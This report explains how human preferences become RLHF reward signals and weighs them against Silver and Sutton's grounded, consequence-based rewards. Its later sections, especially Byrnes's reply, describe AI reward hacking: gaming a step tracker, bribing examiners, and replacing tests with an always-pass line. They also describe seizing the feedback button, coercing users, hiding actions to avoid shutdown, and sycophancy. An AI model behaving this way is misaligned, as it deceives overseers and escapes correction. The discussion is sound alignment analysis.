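# Human judgement as a reward signal for training helpful AI

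## How human judgement becomes a reward signal

Companies build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to help the people who use them. In part of the training, developers ask people which of an assistant's answers they like better, turn their choices into a score, and adjust the model until its answers score higher. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A score built from what people like may not be good enough for training an assistant to help them, because people can like an answer that does them no good. They can also miss what is wrong with an answer, and this risk grows as assistants take on work that few people could check.

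### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward signal, and changes its behaviour to receive higher numbers in future. The rule by which it picks its actions is its policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, gives the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off and receives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds it settles on turning the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because those choices earned more points.

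For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. The policy is the model itself, which gives each possible response a probability. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable.

A language model often has no equivalent of the thermostat's thermometer. Some tasks have a built-in check, such as a program's tests or the right answer to a sum, but others don't. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and then asked which poem was better. No test can settle that question the way a reference book can settle who the president is. Developers who want to train a model on such tasks therefore get the reward from people.

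### From a rater's choice to a score

Lambert imagines two replies to someone who tells an assistant that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A blunt one tells the person to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and then recommends rest. A person paid to judge responses, called a rater, reads both and picks one. One reason for collecting comparisons, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), is that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

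Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for later assistants in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, which could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. The contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Then they ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, for a dataset covering some 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since an ordering of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

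Even so, raters cannot read everything a model writes in training. Developers therefore fit a second model, the reward model, to the choices that raters have already made. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

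Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the two responses score equally, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores one point higher, it wins about 73% of the time, rising to about 88% for a two-point gap and about 95% for a three-point gap. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the recorded comparisons. This quantity is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower, so mistakes change the model more than correct guesses do.

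As Liu and colleagues point out, only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore means that raters would tend to pick a response over others, not that the response is good in absolute terms. The size of a gap reflects how predictable the choice is, not how much is at stake. The gap is large if nearly every rater prefers the reply with the tidier layout, but zero if raters split evenly over a reply with a dangerous error because half of them missed it.

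A choice also reveals little about why the rater made it. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the record does not show which of these qualities decided the choice. The reward model has to infer that from many other pairs. Its single score combines many influences, which Lambert lists in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* as honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. The resulting model predicts choices only roughly. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on raters whose choices had not been used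 in training, the models predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Training against the score

In the last step, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This step needs no human labels, and Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 unlabelled prompts for it.

Maximising the score and nothing else would be unwise, because the reward model is only an estimate of what raters want, and a policy under enough pressure will find responses that score well for the wrong reasons. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper on why trained models agree with users who are wrong, write the objective this way:

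maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The prompt is x, the response is y, π is the policy being trained and π_base is the model it started as. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and is zero when the policy's response probabilities match the starting model's. A larger β increases the optimisation pressure by shrinking the KL penalty, which allows the policy to move further from the starting model to gain reward.

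Papers write this penalty differently, which makes them easy to misread. Ouyang et al. and Lambert multiply the penalty by β instead of dividing by it, so in their formulas a large β keeps the model close to its starting point. Liu et al. do the same with τ. In this report, a larger β always means more pressure.

The objective has an exact solution, at least for an idealised model that can represent any policy. As Shapira and colleagues set out, the best policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(β × r), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that in the panicking presenter example, the starting model writes the blunt and warm replies equally often, and the warm one scores one point higher, which corresponds to 73% of raters preferring it. With β = 1, the trained model writes the warm reply 73% of the time, matching the split among raters. With β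 = 3 it does so 95% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99%, even though 27% of raters preferred the blunt reply.

The method worked very well by the raters' own standard. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred the trained one 85% of the time. Raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. These results are good evidence that the training produces answers that raters like, but weaker evidence that those answers are helpful, because the main test used the same kind of judgement as the training.

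OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same recipe, and for a while RLHF made up most of a model's training after its initial training on text. According to Lambert, it is now one of three parts, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, and most of the recent innovation has been in the third. Developers still use human judgement. Anthropic describes working with crowd workers on "preference selection" in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, and OpenAI lists material from users and human trainers among the training data for GPT-5.6.

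### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward comes once, at the end of a task or response, while a dense reward comes at many points along the way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses both on mathematics problems. The sparse reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. For the dense reward, a process reward model scores the working as well as the answer, giving credit for partial progress. Partial credit can matter a great deal when the policy almost never reaches the right answer by itself, because the policy learns nothing from a reward that is always 0.

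Standard RLHF gives a sparse reward, with one score for each finished response. The score does not show which words earned it, a problem called credit assignment that Zhang (2025) describes in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*. If a reply to the presenter has five useful sentences and one bad one, training makes all six more or less likely together. It discourages the bad sentence in particular only if the policy also produces similar replies without it and those score higher. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) adds that such a coarse signal can make training unstable. One remedy is for people or machines to label the intermediate steps. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these labels can supplement the final score or replace it.

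How often a reward arrives is separate from where it comes from. The thermostat's reward is dense and comes from a measurement. A supervisor who comments on every step of a task also gives a dense reward, but it consists of opinions.

### Who does the judging

"Human feedback" comes from people in different positions. Ouyang and colleagues used crowd raters, whom they recruited through Upwork and Scale AI and selected with a screening test. Crowd raters are available in large numbers and will follow detailed instructions, which shape the result. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. However, crowd raters judge answers to questions they did not ask, and may know little about the subject. An expert, such as a doctor reading medical advice, can catch errors that a crowd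 rater would miss, but experts are scarce and their time is expensive.

Unlike paid raters, end users know what they wanted. Their feedback may be a thumbs-up or, as in an example Lambert shows from ChatGPT, a choice between two answers side by side. But people often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether the response is right. Developers also use AI models to give the judgement they would expect from a person.

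The form of the question also affects what raters can express. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one response even when they saw no difference. Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, lets them declare a tie. According to Lambert, most developers then reduce each comparison to a chosen response and a rejected one.

### What "helpful" can mean

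The person with the presentation might feel better after reading the warm reply and approve of it, meaning that they judge it favourably at the time of reading. Whether the reply met their intent is harder to say, because the message doesn't make clear whether they wanted comfort or help with the slides. Benefit depends on what the reply did for them, including how the talk went the next day. A soothing answer could win approval and give the person the comfort they wanted, but still leave them badly prepared.

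Standard RLHF measures approval, usually from someone other than the user. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that helps users solve their tasks. They used rater preference as their main measure of this, but warned that raters had to infer the user's intention from the prompt alone and might get it wrong. Early in the project, they also asked raters to mark responses as potentially harmful, but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions that raters could answer from the text itself, such as whether a response contained violent content. Raters will have much the same difficulty predicting from the text whether a response will benefit the user.

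People disagree about how well human judgement works as a reward signal. Defenders argue that people are the best available authority on what helps them, and that much of what they want from an assistant can't be measured any other way. Critics would rather reward outcomes, such as whether a talk went well or a patient recovered. Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how often people approve of what benefits them and how closely raters agree with each other and with experts. The two sides also disagree about whether training averages out raters' errors or magnifies them, perhaps to the point where a model learns to mislead its raters. The answers may change when raters give feedback at every step of a long task, or when they need an AI's help to understand what they are judging.

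## The case for letting people's judgements define helpfulness

Defenders of human judgement argue that a user's opinion is part of what makes an answer helpful, that people can judge work they could not do themselves, and that rewards written by hand fail in worse ways. They can also cite several experiments between 2017 and 2022 in which training on human judgement worked.

### The user's authority

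If the person with the presentation says they wanted the warm reply, a developer can hardly tell them they didn't. An explanation is clear if its reader understands it, a tone is right if the reader takes it well, and a reply fits the request if it gives the person what they meant to ask for. A measurement of these qualities that didn't match the reader's judgement would be a bad one. Liu and colleagues also point out that qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity are hard to pin down as a single correct response, so a developer can't easily write out the right answer for a model to copy.

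In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They expected human feedback to have its biggest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but difficult to formalise. They did, however, tell the workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to try to reward only answers that were also honest.

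A patient can say with authority that a doctor's explanation of a dose was clear without knowing whether the dose was right.

The authority to judge what is helpful also belongs to the user, but the person doing the judging is usually someone else. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their models to the preferences of a particular group of paid contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who might want something their own users don't, such as a model that keeps people on a platform as long as possible.

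Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspected that this instruction made their model hedge so much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately, followed by a list of the factors involved, although the pumpkin would probably explode. The argument from the user's authority therefore supports feedback from users better than feedback from hired raters, and it supports either one only on questions that a reader can settle by reading.

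### Judging work you could not do

People can recognise some behaviours that they can't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for training such behaviours. A person watched two clips of the robot moving, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or said that they couldn't compare them. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot trained on the model's scores, and the person kept comparing new clips as the robot improved. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

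The researchers themselves gave the feedback on the backflip, but very little was needed, and later work taught a harder movement with even less. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the same robot learned a double backflip from 300 queries. This required a reward model that could use earlier parts of the movement to track the number of rotations. The robot never learned the double backflip with a reward model that scored each moment separately.

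A model that copies a human demonstrator usually ends up no better than the demonstrator. Training on feedback can avoid this limit because the trainer only has to judge the behaviour accurately and doesn't have to be an expert at performing it (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, 2019). The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) adds that people who find a task too difficult to demonstrate typically still know what good performance looks like.

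*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) measured this with an Atari bowling game. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then spent 15 minutes watching an agent bowl and scoring its behaviour as good or bad. The agent learned to predict its trainer's feedback from the screen and took whichever action it expected the trainer to rate highest. Six of the nine agents finished with better scores than the people who had trained them. On average, the agents passed their trainers after seven minutes and an expert human player after 15. Two standard methods that learned from the game's own score made no progress in the same time, and earlier attempts had failed even with 50 to 100 million training steps, probably because points arrive so rarely.

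The experiment involved only one game and nine people, but the game keeps score, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agents. The game also made the judging easy. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to wait until they could see how many pins had fallen before giving feedback, usually two to four seconds after the action that mattered. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise a good throw once they have seen its result, but it provides little evidence about whether they could recognise one from the way the ball left the bowler's hand.

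Jan Leike, who co-wrote the backflip paper and later led alignment research at OpenAI, has made the much broader claim that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this "a very general principle" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, but told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, more cautiously, that it holds for a lot of the tasks we care about. It doesn't hold for every task. In an example from Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Leike replied that such exceptions matter only if they include something we want AI to do, and he thought that academic research was not one of them.

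How well human judgement works as a reward depends largely on whether people can see mistakes. It is easy to see when a robot fails a backflip, but a program that goes wrong only on rare inputs looks much like one that works, and a reviewer who isn't allowed to run it may find it as hard to judge as to write. Christiano and colleagues had this problem on a small scale. In the Atari game Qbert, their agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. The standard rewards for their simulated robots also included a penalty for using too much force at the joints. Raters can't see force in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty, which meant that raters were asked to match a reward without the part they would have missed.

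Developers have mostly been able to pay people to judge ordinary assistant answers. Leike made this point in another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but added that "eventually that won't be true anymore".

### Rewards that nobody can write down

To train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, you need a reward based on its sensor readings, but it isn't clear how to define "clean" or "scrambled" in those terms. Christiano and colleagues, who gave these examples, warned that a robot trained on a simple approximation will often satisfy the approximation but not the person. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) attributed part of the difficulty to users having only an implicit understanding of the task. For example, people can recognise a clean table but would struggle to list everything that makes it clean.

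According to OpenAI's blog post on the work, *learning from human preferences*, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It succeeded, but the flip was much less elegant than the one trained from human feedback, which took half the time. DeepMind (2017), in its own post on the project, made the more serious point that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

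People can also give better guidance than a perfectly correct score. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that starts out acting at random seldom overtakes another car, so it has little to learn from. Raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed one that learned from the game's points.

The obvious formulas for scoring language work poorly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They compared their reward model with ROUGE, a long-established formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a human-written one. When they used each to pick the best of many candidate summaries, adding more candidates stopped improving ROUGE's picks sooner, and even at their best those picks were substantially less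 popular with raters than the reward model's. ROUGE also became less reliable as the models improved. It agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only by imitation, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on feedback.

Ouyang and colleagues found a similar gap between what is easy to score and what people ask for. They trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of standard language tasks, FLAN and T0, many of which have answers that a computer can mark. Raters preferred the model trained on human feedback to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The researchers thought this was partly because classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

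These comparisons favour human judgement, but less strongly than they seem to. In both language studies, raters decided which method won, and one of the methods had been trained on raters' choices. A learned reward can also go wrong in the same way as a hand-written one. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, using simulated raters, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Stiennon and colleagues found that their summaries got worse if they trained too hard against the reward model. People have to keep supplying judgements as the policy changes. A developer could also avoid relying on either a formula or an opinion by waiting to measure what an answer led to.

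### The experimental record

The clearest evidence that the method works comes from tasks that already had a reward. Christiano and colleagues took eight simulated robot tasks, hid the reward from the agent, and trained it on people's choices instead. Most of the feedback came from contractors, who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. With 700 comparisons, the agents scored nearly as well on the real reward as agents trained on it. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed, although the agents learned a good deal on most of them.

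The method's low cost mattered almost as much as the agent's scores. Earlier methods that used human feedback directly would have needed people to watch the agent for hundreds or thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues needed people to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. They estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for the computing.

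Stiennon and colleagues then showed that the approach could work for text. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of online posts and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one by the post's author. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, which cover more of the post. The larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still beat the human summaries about 65% of the time after correcting for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, which it had never trained on.

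The result that did most to establish the method came two years later, when raters preferred Ouyang and colleagues' small model to the far larger GPT-3. Their model of the same size as GPT-3 beat it 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3.

Win rates like these can't show whether preference was the right thing to measure. If raters overlook a certain kind of error, they will overlook it in both the training data and the evaluation, so it won't lower the win rate.

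Ouyang and colleagues also measured more than preference. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, their models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People judged these answers too, but they were answering a narrow question with the source text in front of them. The models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model from the famous comparison, which did slightly worse on that test than a GPT-3 of the same size, so raters could strongly prefer a model that was no more truthful. The researchers found no improvement in social bias.

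Developers still use human judgement in training in 2026, alongside the newer kinds of reward described earlier. They evidently think it is worth paying for, but their continued use of it doesn't show how much it contributes to their models' helpfulness.

### A first step

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work and later ran OpenAI's team on training language models from feedback, has defended the method more modestly than most of its supporters. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he starts from the view that the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it towards the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, and thought they might prove totally unworkable, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system could behave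 well throughout training and then do serious harm before anyone could correct it.

He worked on it anyway because the more ambitious ideas needed it. In debate, for example, AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge, and in other ideas AI assistants help the raters directly. All of them involve learning from judgements that are expensive to collect, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical even in its basic form. He also argued that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by speculating about it.

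Some people who work on AI safety thought research on RLHF did more harm than good. One of their objections was that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that looks fine but isn't. Christiano accepted that such behaviour exists, but replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with weak raters and have stronger ones check the results. He also thought that RLHF makes it much easier to produce realistic examples of such problems for researchers to study, including models that mislead their overseers.

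Another objection was that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano answered that its commercial effect had been small so far, since imitating good examples works nearly as well. If he is right, the method's success is a weaker argument for using it. But he seems to have understated the difference, because Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the full method to imitation alone about 73% of the time. However, Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford to collect as many high-quality human examples, so their study can't show whether the same effort spent on examples would have done as well.

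Christiano did not count every improvement to RLHF as progress on safety. He wanted work on cases where raters can't easily tell whether an answer is correct and no other feedback is available. He also conceded that if training on human evaluations proved impractical, this would be a powerful argument against the research, because most of the benefits he claimed for it would not be real. He didn't believe anyone had shown that it was impractical.

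## The case for rewarding consequences instead of judgements

Christiano worried that human judgement might become too difficult or too expensive to collect. David Silver and Richard Sutton object to it even when it is cheap and easy to collect. Silver worked on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an agent rewarded for what people think of its actions can't get far beyond what those people already understand. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the agent for the consequences of its actions.

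### Prejudgement

Suppose an assistant invents a cake recipe. An expert reads it, thinks it has too much salt, and picks a more familiar recipe. Silver and Sutton call this a prejudgement, because the expert judges the recipe before anyone has baked it. Their other examples are experts who judge a health assistant's advice, a tutor's teaching or a science agent's proposed experiment. Most feedback in standard RLHF is prejudgement.

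Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement usually puts a ceiling on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies whose value its raters fail to see. The formulas for RLHF show how this would happen. Suppose the salty cake is better, but only 27% of raters choose it after reading the two recipes, the same share that preferred the blunt reply to the presenter. With β = 3, a model that initially wrote both recipes equally often would end up writing the better one only about 5% of the time. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters wouldn't help, since the reward model already predicts their choices correctly, and stronger optimisation would make the model write the better recipe even less often.

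Silver and Sutton also draw on the history of physics. An agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Raters from either period would probably have marked down the answers that later replaced their own. People moved on from these explanations because they ran experiments. Their example from AI is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play.

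The ceiling that human judgement puts on an agent may be higher than this argument suggests, because it depends on what raters can recognise, not on what they can do themselves. The people who trained the bowling agents and the backflipping robot also saw the pins fall and the robot land before judging. Some of the best evidence for human feedback therefore comes from people judging consequences, which is close to what Silver and Sutton recommend.

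Silver and Sutton call the ceiling "impenetrable", but they report no experiment measuring where it lies for an assistant's answers. Raters can also learn, and those who look up a source or run a program will notice things they would miss by only reading the answer.

### Grounded rewards

A grounded reward comes from the agent's environment after the agent acts. For a health assistant, it might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. For an agent looking for stronger materials, it might include a material's tensile strength in a simulator.

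Silver and Sutton also count people's reports of their own experience as grounded rewards, since people are part of the environment. Someone might report whether a cake was tasty, how tired they felt after exercising or how much their head hurt. Even a child can give a grounded reward after eating a slice of cake, while a hundred professional bakers who have only read the recipe are prejudging it. Silver and Sutton expect an assistant that learns from people's reports of their experience to give better help than one that learns from an expert's prejudgement.

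A single thumbs-up can reflect both a consequence and a prediction. Someone nervous about tomorrow's talk might give a warm reply a thumbs-up partly because it has already calmed them down and partly because they expect its advice to work when they give the talk.

A joke or a bedtime story is meant mostly to get a reaction from the reader, so the reader's opinion of it is about as grounded as a reward can be. Silver and Sutton's argument therefore leaves users with much of their authority to judge answers. It is a stronger objection to using hired raters, who have to guess how an answer will affect somebody else.

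### Tuning the reward to the user

An agent that maximised a single measurement, such as heart rate, would be no use as a general assistant. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that changes with the user's goal. It would be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and puts out one number. A weighted sum is the simplest version of the idea:

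reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Each s is a measured signal, such as steps walked or an exam score, and each w is its weight. Learning happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent changes its behaviour to raise the reward under the current weights. At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the weights to raise that satisfaction.

One of the paper's examples is a user who asks for help learning Spanish, where the reward could be the user's exam results. Suppose the agent tries two kinds of lesson. A month of grammar drills raises the learner's written exam score by 12 points, and a month of conversation practice raises it by 8. If only the written exam counts, the agent will settle on drills.

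The learner then complains that they still can't talk to their partner's family, so the system adds a speaking test to the reward. Drills raise the speaking score by 2 points and conversation raises it by 10. If the two tests have equal weight, the total reward is now 14 for drills and 18 for conversation, so the agent switches to conversation. It would switch whenever the speaking test had more than half the weight of the written test.

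The learner never had to rate a lesson, and one complaint changed how the agent values every later lesson. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can support a large amount of independent learning in this way.

Human approval is still at the top of the scheme. According to a footnote, grounded human feedback could be treated as the agent's overall objective, with the measured signals combined to serve it. This is better than asking a stranger to compare two lesson plans, because the learner has taken the lessons and can judge how the whole course is going. But a learner may be happiest with a tutor who keeps the lessons easy and praises their accent. If so, the upper level will give less weight to any test that lowers the learner's approval.

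### What automatic checks have achieved

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, made a similar complaint about RLHF (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He called the reward model "just a vibe check" that gives high scores to answers raters seem to like, whether or not they solve the problem. He said developers can't train against it for long before the language model learns to game it. In his view, nobody had yet convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards working on a language model at scale in an open domain, because such rewards are hard to get. He asked how anyone would objectively score a summary, a joke, an answer to a slightly ambiguous software question or a program rewritten from Java into Python.

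The last of these is easier than the others, because a developer can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Rewards from automatic checks work this way. The model writes a program and a computer tests it, or the model writes a formal proof and a proof checker verifies every step. No rater has to like the answer, and checking another attempt takes very little work.

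Silver and Sutton's main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof system. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By November 2026, AI had moved from competition problems to some of the hardest open ones. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and their original proof was too long for any panel of raters to read line by line. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to 76,000.

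Results like this show how useful a reliable check is, but not how much of Claude's ability came from training on such checks. Claude first learned from a huge amount of human text, and Anthropic also uses human preferences to train it. Broader evidence does suggest that training on reliable checks helps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

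The measurements themselves favour tasks with clear answers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is known for a graph of the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's warning that all the tasks behind the graph were scored automatically, and that such tasks tend to be less open-ended and require fewer value judgements.

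METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from a report in MIT Technology Review. On one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful. On another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

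The difference must depend on more than whether a computer can check the answer. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models, even though code is one of the easier things to test.

METR also had to ask its own staff whether the designs were good. When a task has no automatic check, researchers need human judgement even to evaluate a model trained on automatic checks.

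### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will learn mainly from experience. But he argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that Silver and Sutton have no workable way to make such an agent want what its users want.

Measured signals can be gamed, just as raters can. A fitness agent rewarded for the steps a wearable tracker records can raise its reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. An AI Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results can bribe or threaten the examiner. These agents have a lot of freedom to act, but reward hacking doesn't require that much. Byrnes also mentions a coding model that could earn full marks by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

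Byrnes thinks that putting people back into the reward doesn't remove the problem. Silver suggested on a DeepMind podcast that an agent could notice when it was causing distress and change course, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replied that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness can also get them by forcing people to show them, or by altering people so that they do. Similarly, if feedback comes from a button, a capable enough agent has a reason to take control of the button.

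He also objects to the two-level scheme. He imagines it as a system that sets the weights on 100 signals, and argues that a clever method of choosing among the possible settings, which he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", doesn't help if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour.

Silver and Sutton accept that their approach will increase some risks, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". But they think people could often correct a bad reward by trial and error. In the well-known story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, they argue, signs of human concern would change the reward long before the AI had finished.

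Byrnes agrees that trial and error works today. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects the method to fail once an agent can plan how to avoid being switched off, because it could then hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

One commenter on his post described how they thought a sympathetic reader of Silver would respond. Such a reader would accept that the plan was incomplete but expect researchers to have time to fix it before AI could do irreversible damage. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem can be solved at all.

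Another argued that reward hacking would hold back capabilities as well as safety. An agent that earns its reward with convincing papers whose results are false, or with code that doesn't work, isn't much use, so developers would have to solve the problem before they could build very powerful agents. Byrnes thought developers could easily get round this in the short term by telling the AI to earn a billion dollars, and pressing the reward button only after the money was in the bank and they had checked where it came from. A person can do this without understanding the AI's methods, just as they can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

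The commenter objected that putting a person back into the process would lose most of the value of automating it. Byrnes replied that the AI would still do all the work, and the person would only judge the result. But these rewards would be very sparse, so the method needs an agent that can learn from them. He also thought it would fail for AI safety research, where people may never find out that a persuasive answer was wrong.

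A third commenter thought that human feedback would prevent the more extreme cases, because an agent that tried to coerce its user during training would get negative feedback before it was strong enough to succeed. They thought it more realistic that an AI would learn to make proposals that convince people but don't work. Byrnes doubted that early lessons would last, because a chess program learns early on that losing its queen is bad and still discovers later that sacrificing it can win the game.

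For today's assistants, the more pressing danger is a proposal that convinces people but doesn't work, since an AI can produce one without being able to overpower anyone. Byrnes was less worried about the language models of 2025, because most of their behaviour came from imitating human text. His delayed button is also a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, and it is useful for the reason they give, which is that the person judges after seeing the result. It works only if the person can eventually tell whether the work succeeded and the AI can't press the button itself.

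### Where measurement runs out

Much of what people ask an assistant for has no outcome that a developer could measure. Someone might want help writing to a grieving friend or deciding whether to have children. The friend may never mention the letter, and nobody can observe how the person's life would have gone if they had decided differently. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, which covered Silver and Sutton's essay, described problems without a clear right or wrong answer as perhaps the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning. Developers can have an AI judge score answers to such problems against written criteria, but the score is still a judgement.

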